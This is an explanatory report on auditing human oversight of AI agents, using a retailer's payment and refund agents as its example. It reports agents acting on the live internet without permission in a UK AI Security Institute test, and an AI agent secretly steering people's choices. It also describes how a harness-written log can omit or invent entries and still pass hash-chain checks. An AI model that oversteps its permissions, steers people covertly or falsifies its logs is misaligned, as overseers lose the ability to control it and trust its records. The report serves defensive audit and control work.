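*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) says software should create each record when the event happens. Someone who reconstructs June's approvals in July will probably fill the gaps with what should have happened. Zagarella's *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (2026), a draft submitted to the body that sets internet standards, proposes a field that marks whether a check came before the action. At the retailer, that field would expose a payment sent at 2:58 but approved at 3:05.

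Surapani and colleagues warn that a full log may contain personal data and credential details, which make it a valuable target. An auditor of refunds needs the order number, amount and account, but seldom the customer's messages, so the retailer can store those messages separately and let fewer people read them.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

If the agent or its harness writes the only log, the auditor is relying on the software under examination. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that the harness was the log's only writer in all of them. A company can protect such a log with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a digest of the one before, so a later edit breaks the chain. The researchers added a hash chain to one harness, then made it omit or invent entries as it ran. The chain passed verification for all 28 false records,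 because nobody had changed them after the harness wrote them.

Careful reading missed most alterations to the records. Researchers made one alteration in each of 115 records and showed them to a panel of people, who noticed 37% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 10% of the clean records. An AI reader caught 49% and wrongly suspected 5%. Comparing the log with a second one kept outside the harness worked far better. It detected 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The comparison works only if the agent can't reach the second log.

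Software can lose log entries even when it isn't designed to hide anything. SWE-agent, an unmodified coding harness, failed to record some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. In a separate test, *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* found that when several programs wrote to one log at the same time, about 10% of records were lost with two programs and 31% with eight, and nothing reported the loss.

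The retailer already has independent records of payments, because the bank and the payment processor keep their own. It can get independent records of approvals by running the approval application separately from the harness. The service that issues credentials can provide them for halts and restarts, since it records when someone revoked the agent's credentials and when the agent received new ones.

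### Turning a promise into a claim someone can check

The retailer may tell its auditor that "a person approves every supplier payment". Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that nobody can check a claim like this until it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period, the records and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict. For example, the auditor could check whether every supplier payment the agent sent in June fell within an approval that the finance manager or her deputy had already given for that payee, account, amount and invoice. To do so, the auditor would compare the harness's log, the approval application's log and the bank statement.

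If the approval log is complete, one payment without an approval contradicts the claim that every payment was approved. To support the claim, the auditor has to account for every payment. If the approval application lost an hour of records, the auditor can't tell whether payments in that hour were approved, and Zhao would report the lost log as a separate failure.

If the bank statement shows 151 transfers from the agent's account and the harness's log shows 150, the agent may have paid someone by another route, the harness may have lost an entry, or an employee may have used the same account. A signed log can't show which of these happened, because a valid signature doesn't show whether entries are missing. Giving the agent its own bank login would at least rule out the employee.

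In Zhao's invented example, a company's agent sends emails, and a user confirms one of them in the agent's chat window. The company's policy requires a matching approval on its authorization server, but the server has none. That email alone contradicts the company's claim. Even a matching approval would not show that the approver understood the message.

### Rechecking finished payments

An auditor can also have someone slowly recheck a sample of finished payments. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a rule for the sample size. If n payments are checked and none has an error, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that fewer than one refund in 1,000 is wrong therefore takes about 3,000 refunds with no errors. The agent issues that many in three days, and one person could recheck them in 50 hours at a minute each.

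To show that fewer than one in 500 supplier payments is wrong, an auditor would need to check 1,500 of them, or 300 days' worth, and find no errors. The auditor would do better to check the riskiest payments, such as those to recently changed accounts, those approved by deputies and those approved just before six. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, an Australian government report by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), suggests asking reviewers to reconstruct finished work from the records and identify where someone could have intervened. If a colleague can't work out from the file why the finance manager approved a payment, the file is incomplete.

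Refusal rates are misleading when decisions are few. According to Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing. But if one supplier request in 500 is wrong, a manager who catches 60% of the bad ones will still refuse none in about one year out of nine. A high refusal rate doesn't prove good oversight either, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures.

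Review time is more informative if the auditor compares it with the amount of material. If the evidence for a supplier payment takes five minutes to read and the manager usually approves after 20 seconds, she can't be reading it all on that screen. She may have checked the invoice on paper earlier, so the auditor should ask her first. A long review time proves little, because she could have left the page open during lunch.

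AI agents sometimes produce too much text for people to review. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text) while solving one mathematical problem. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that one person would need at least 3,500 years to read them. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and slowing or pausing less important agents when requests exceed it.

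### Planting bad requests

US airport security inserts fake images of weapons into screeners' live X-ray feeds to measure how often the screeners spot them. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results the testers keep secret. Pistillo and colleagues propose similar tests for AI developers, in which testers plant flaws in the agents' work and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers.

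Researchers at Apollo Research found no published test of this kind on the human reviewers at any developer. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. Apollo tests developers' safeguards and could gain business if such tests were required, but the gap is real if the companies' own statements are accurate.

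The retailer could plant 20 bad supplier requests a year. Some would have a changed account number, and others would repeat a paid invoice or exceed the contract price. The harness must block a planted payment even if the manager approves it, and the agent must not have access to the list of planted requests. The auditor should also count the legitimate requests the manager refuses, because a manager who refused everything would catch every planted one.

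If she caught 12 of the 20, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. That is enough to distinguish her from someone who catches 5%, the rate at which reviewing supplier payments only just pays for itself, but not enough to establish that a redesigned approval screen raised her rate from 60% to 70%.

Planted requests also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Twenty a year would raise the share of bad requests from one in 500 to about one in 78, and people look harder for things they expect to find. Pistillo and colleagues accept that people who suspect a test behave differently, so the results probably overstate everyday performance. But if the tests never stop, the extra vigilance is useful.

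In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people checked a coding agent's work that contained hidden defects. One program ignored refunds when it added up a member's charges. Participants resolved 27.8% of the defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. Part of the rise may come from learning what kind of defect to look for, so the retailer should keep changing the kind of error it plants.

Reid and colleagues also suggest replaying past near misses. Experts with plenty of time first establish the right answer, and the company then sees what reviewers catch under their normal workload. Comparing the two helps show whether reviewers miss problems for lack of time or lack of skill.

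### Checking who holds each right

The auditor should compare the retailer's table of rights with the permissions in its software. Common discrepancies include a deputy whose authority ended in May but whose login still works, and an engineer who can, on their own, change the approval rules. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), auditors need to see the versions of the policy, model and harness in use, what each credential permits, and any overrides.

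A list of permissions can be wrong, so the auditor should also test the permissions. If the clerk tries to approve a test payment that the clerk entered, or an engineer tries to raise the refund limit, the attempt should fail.

The auditor should then phone the people who may halt the agent, including the engineer on the night rota, and ask what they would do if it issued three wrong refunds. Someone who answers "I'd call my manager" doesn't know that they may halt the agent themselves.

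### Four guarantees to test

Khan sets out four guarantees that people reasonably expect from software with approval and stop controls. The retailer can test each one with a simulated bank and payment processor.

| Guarantee | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that needs approval runs while the approval is pending | Leave several test payments unanswered for an hour while the agent does other work | The simulated bank receives any of them |
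| A rejected action never runs | Refuse a payment, then let the agent continue and later restart the harness | The payment arrives at any point |
| A resumed action runs once | Approve a payment, kill the harness just after it sends the request, then resume | The bank receives two transfers |
| Nothing takes effect after a halt | Halt the agent at many different moments | The processor accepts a refund after the screen shows "stopped" |

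In July 2026 Khan found that none of six widely used frameworks met all four guarantees.

The tester has to look for failures at the simulated bank, because an action counts only when it takes effect outside the harness. Repeating each test 30 times, as suggested earlier for timing faults, would still leave about a 21% chance of missing a fault that appears on average once in 20 attempts.

The retailer should also check that approved payments go out on time, because a harness that made no payments would pass all four tests.

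### Stand-down drills

A stand-down drill tests a halt from beginning to end. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes it as telling an agent to stop, then checking that it can no longer reach any systems and is doing nothing. Agents that work as a team must go through the drill together.

In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes giving a test agent several harmless simulated changes to make, including a pending message to a supplier and a queued account update. An authorized employee withdraws permission halfway through. Someone then independently checks whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials stopped working, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded all of this.

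The retailer would run test copies of its refund agent, its payment agent and their helpers. It would schedule some refunds for the evening and leave one supplier payment waiting for approval. The tester would then make the refund agent start refunding the wrong account, without telling the supervisor on shift. The observers should watch for a full day after the halt, long enough for the evening refunds to come due and the hourly job to try to start a new run.

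The drill should time each stage separately, because timing only the stop button would miss any delay before someone presses it. Pistillo and colleagues distinguish the time from an agent's action to an alert, from the alert to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but staff killed the run two and a half hours after the review began. In those two and a half hours, the retailer's agent would have sent more than 100 wrong refunds.

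In July 2026, agents in one of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests acted on the live internet without permission. According to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, the institute detected unusual data transfers, then ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The article proposes judging a halt by its effects, within whatever time the task allows.

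During the drill, the finance manager could phone the supervisor and demand that payments resume, to test whether the halt stays in place. Staff should also practise checking unfinished payments and altered records. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* treats these checks as part of an emergency response.

Halting the live agent for ten minutes delays only about seven refunds, so the retailer can run this drill every month or so. It should also run the drill whenever it adds an agent or changes the harness.

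### Finding unauthorized restarts

To find unauthorized restarts, the auditor compares every start of the agent after a halt with the restarts that the head of risk or a deputy authorized. The start times should come from outside the harness, for example from the credential service and the processor's record of the first refund after each halt. A start without a matching authorization needs an explanation even if no money went missing, because a scheduler or a well-meaning engineer may have caused it. An authorization dated after the first refund also counts as a failure.

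The drill can include trying to restart the agent without permission. Testers can use an engineer's ordinary login to try to clear the halt record and renew the credentials. They can also cut the link to the model to check that the harness doesn't switch to the backup and carry on.

Auditors can test the head of risk's judgment as well. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed proposals among the decisions a company reserves for people and counting how many the people override. At the retailer, a tester could submit a restart request that lists every refund but leaves out a $200,000 transfer with no recorded result. The test matters most if an agent drafts the repair report. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting 86% of the time.

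### What the law and the standards ask for

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to keep logs automatically throughout their lifetime. The duty to make human oversight possible is separate, as *Agentic process evidence* points out, so a company could keep a complete log of a system that nobody oversaw. Zhao adds that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. Article 12, like the Act's other high-risk rules, normally won't cover the retailer's payments agent.

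ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires a documented AI policy and whatever operational controls the organisation selects. *Agentic process evidence* notes that the standard doesn't specify a log of what an agent did in each session. A retailer could therefore follow the standard without measuring how long a halt takes, if it hasn't selected that as a control.

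Under MANAGE 2.4 of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, organisations should have mechanisms to override, disengage or deactivate AI systems that behave inconsistently with their intended use, and should make sure people understand their responsibilities for doing so. A drill would be a good way to show this, but the item doesn't specify one.

Security control catalogues are similarly brief. myctrl.tools' *AAT-29.13—Agent Kill Switch / User Control* calls for mechanisms that let authorized people halt an agent immediately. Unlike California's plan for continuing independent checks of shutdown mechanisms, the item doesn't mention testing, so an auditor could mark it as met after seeing a stop button that nobody has tested.

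More detailed standards are being developed. Zhao reports that an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft in September 2026 and that a European one was awaiting approval. An internet draft on agent identity lists the minimum fields for an audit record, which include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A retailer that recorded only those fields would know that its agent had asked to make a payment, but not who would receive it.

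*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the work of logging. An agent's developer should build software that captures inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, while the company that deploys the agent should protect the logs and set up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them must keep their records consistent. A retailer that buys an agent should therefore check what the agent can record before signing the contract, because the retailer can't configure it to log information that the developer's software doesn't capture.

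### Who is independent enough to check

Nobody should audit the use of a right they hold. The retailer's head of risk decides on restarts and reviews halts, so somebody else has to audit both. A larger company could use an internal auditor who reports to the directors, and a small one could ask its outside accountant. The auditor needs direct, read-only access to the bank's records, the approval application and the credential service, because the engineer who maintains the agent could leave something out of any files they supplied.

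*When Agents Act Unwatched* advises against using "verified" by itself. A report should name who checked, what evidence they used, how independent they were of the people or software being checked, and why they stopped looking. For example, the auditor could write that the outside accountant matched all 150 of June's supplier payments to approvals, using the bank's statement and a log supplied by the retailer's engineer. A reader can then see that the log is weaker evidence than the bank statement.

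An AI model can check far more payments than an accountant can, but it may be prone to the same mistakes as the agent. Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the checker's miss rate on the agent's own mistakes by its miss rate on mistakes planted independently. A ratio of 1 indicates that the checker and the agent fail independently. If the retailer's checking model missed 30% of the agent's mistakes but only 10% of those planted by staff, the ratio would be 3, and tests using only planted mistakes would understate its miss rate on the agent's mistakes by a factor of three. Buying the checker from a different company doesn't guarantee independence, because both companies may have trained their models on much of the same public text.

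An outside auditor also needs the right to see and publish the evidence. Pistillo and colleagues point out that even METR's November assessment of Anthropic was published with most of the decisive evidence redacted. The harder case for the retailer is a rented agent whose logs the vendor holds. Zhao advises buyers to ask whether they or an auditor they appoint can obtain the records. The contract should also let the auditor run a stand-down drill on the agent and its helpers, because the vendor's status page could show everything stopped while a scheduled refund was still waiting to go out.
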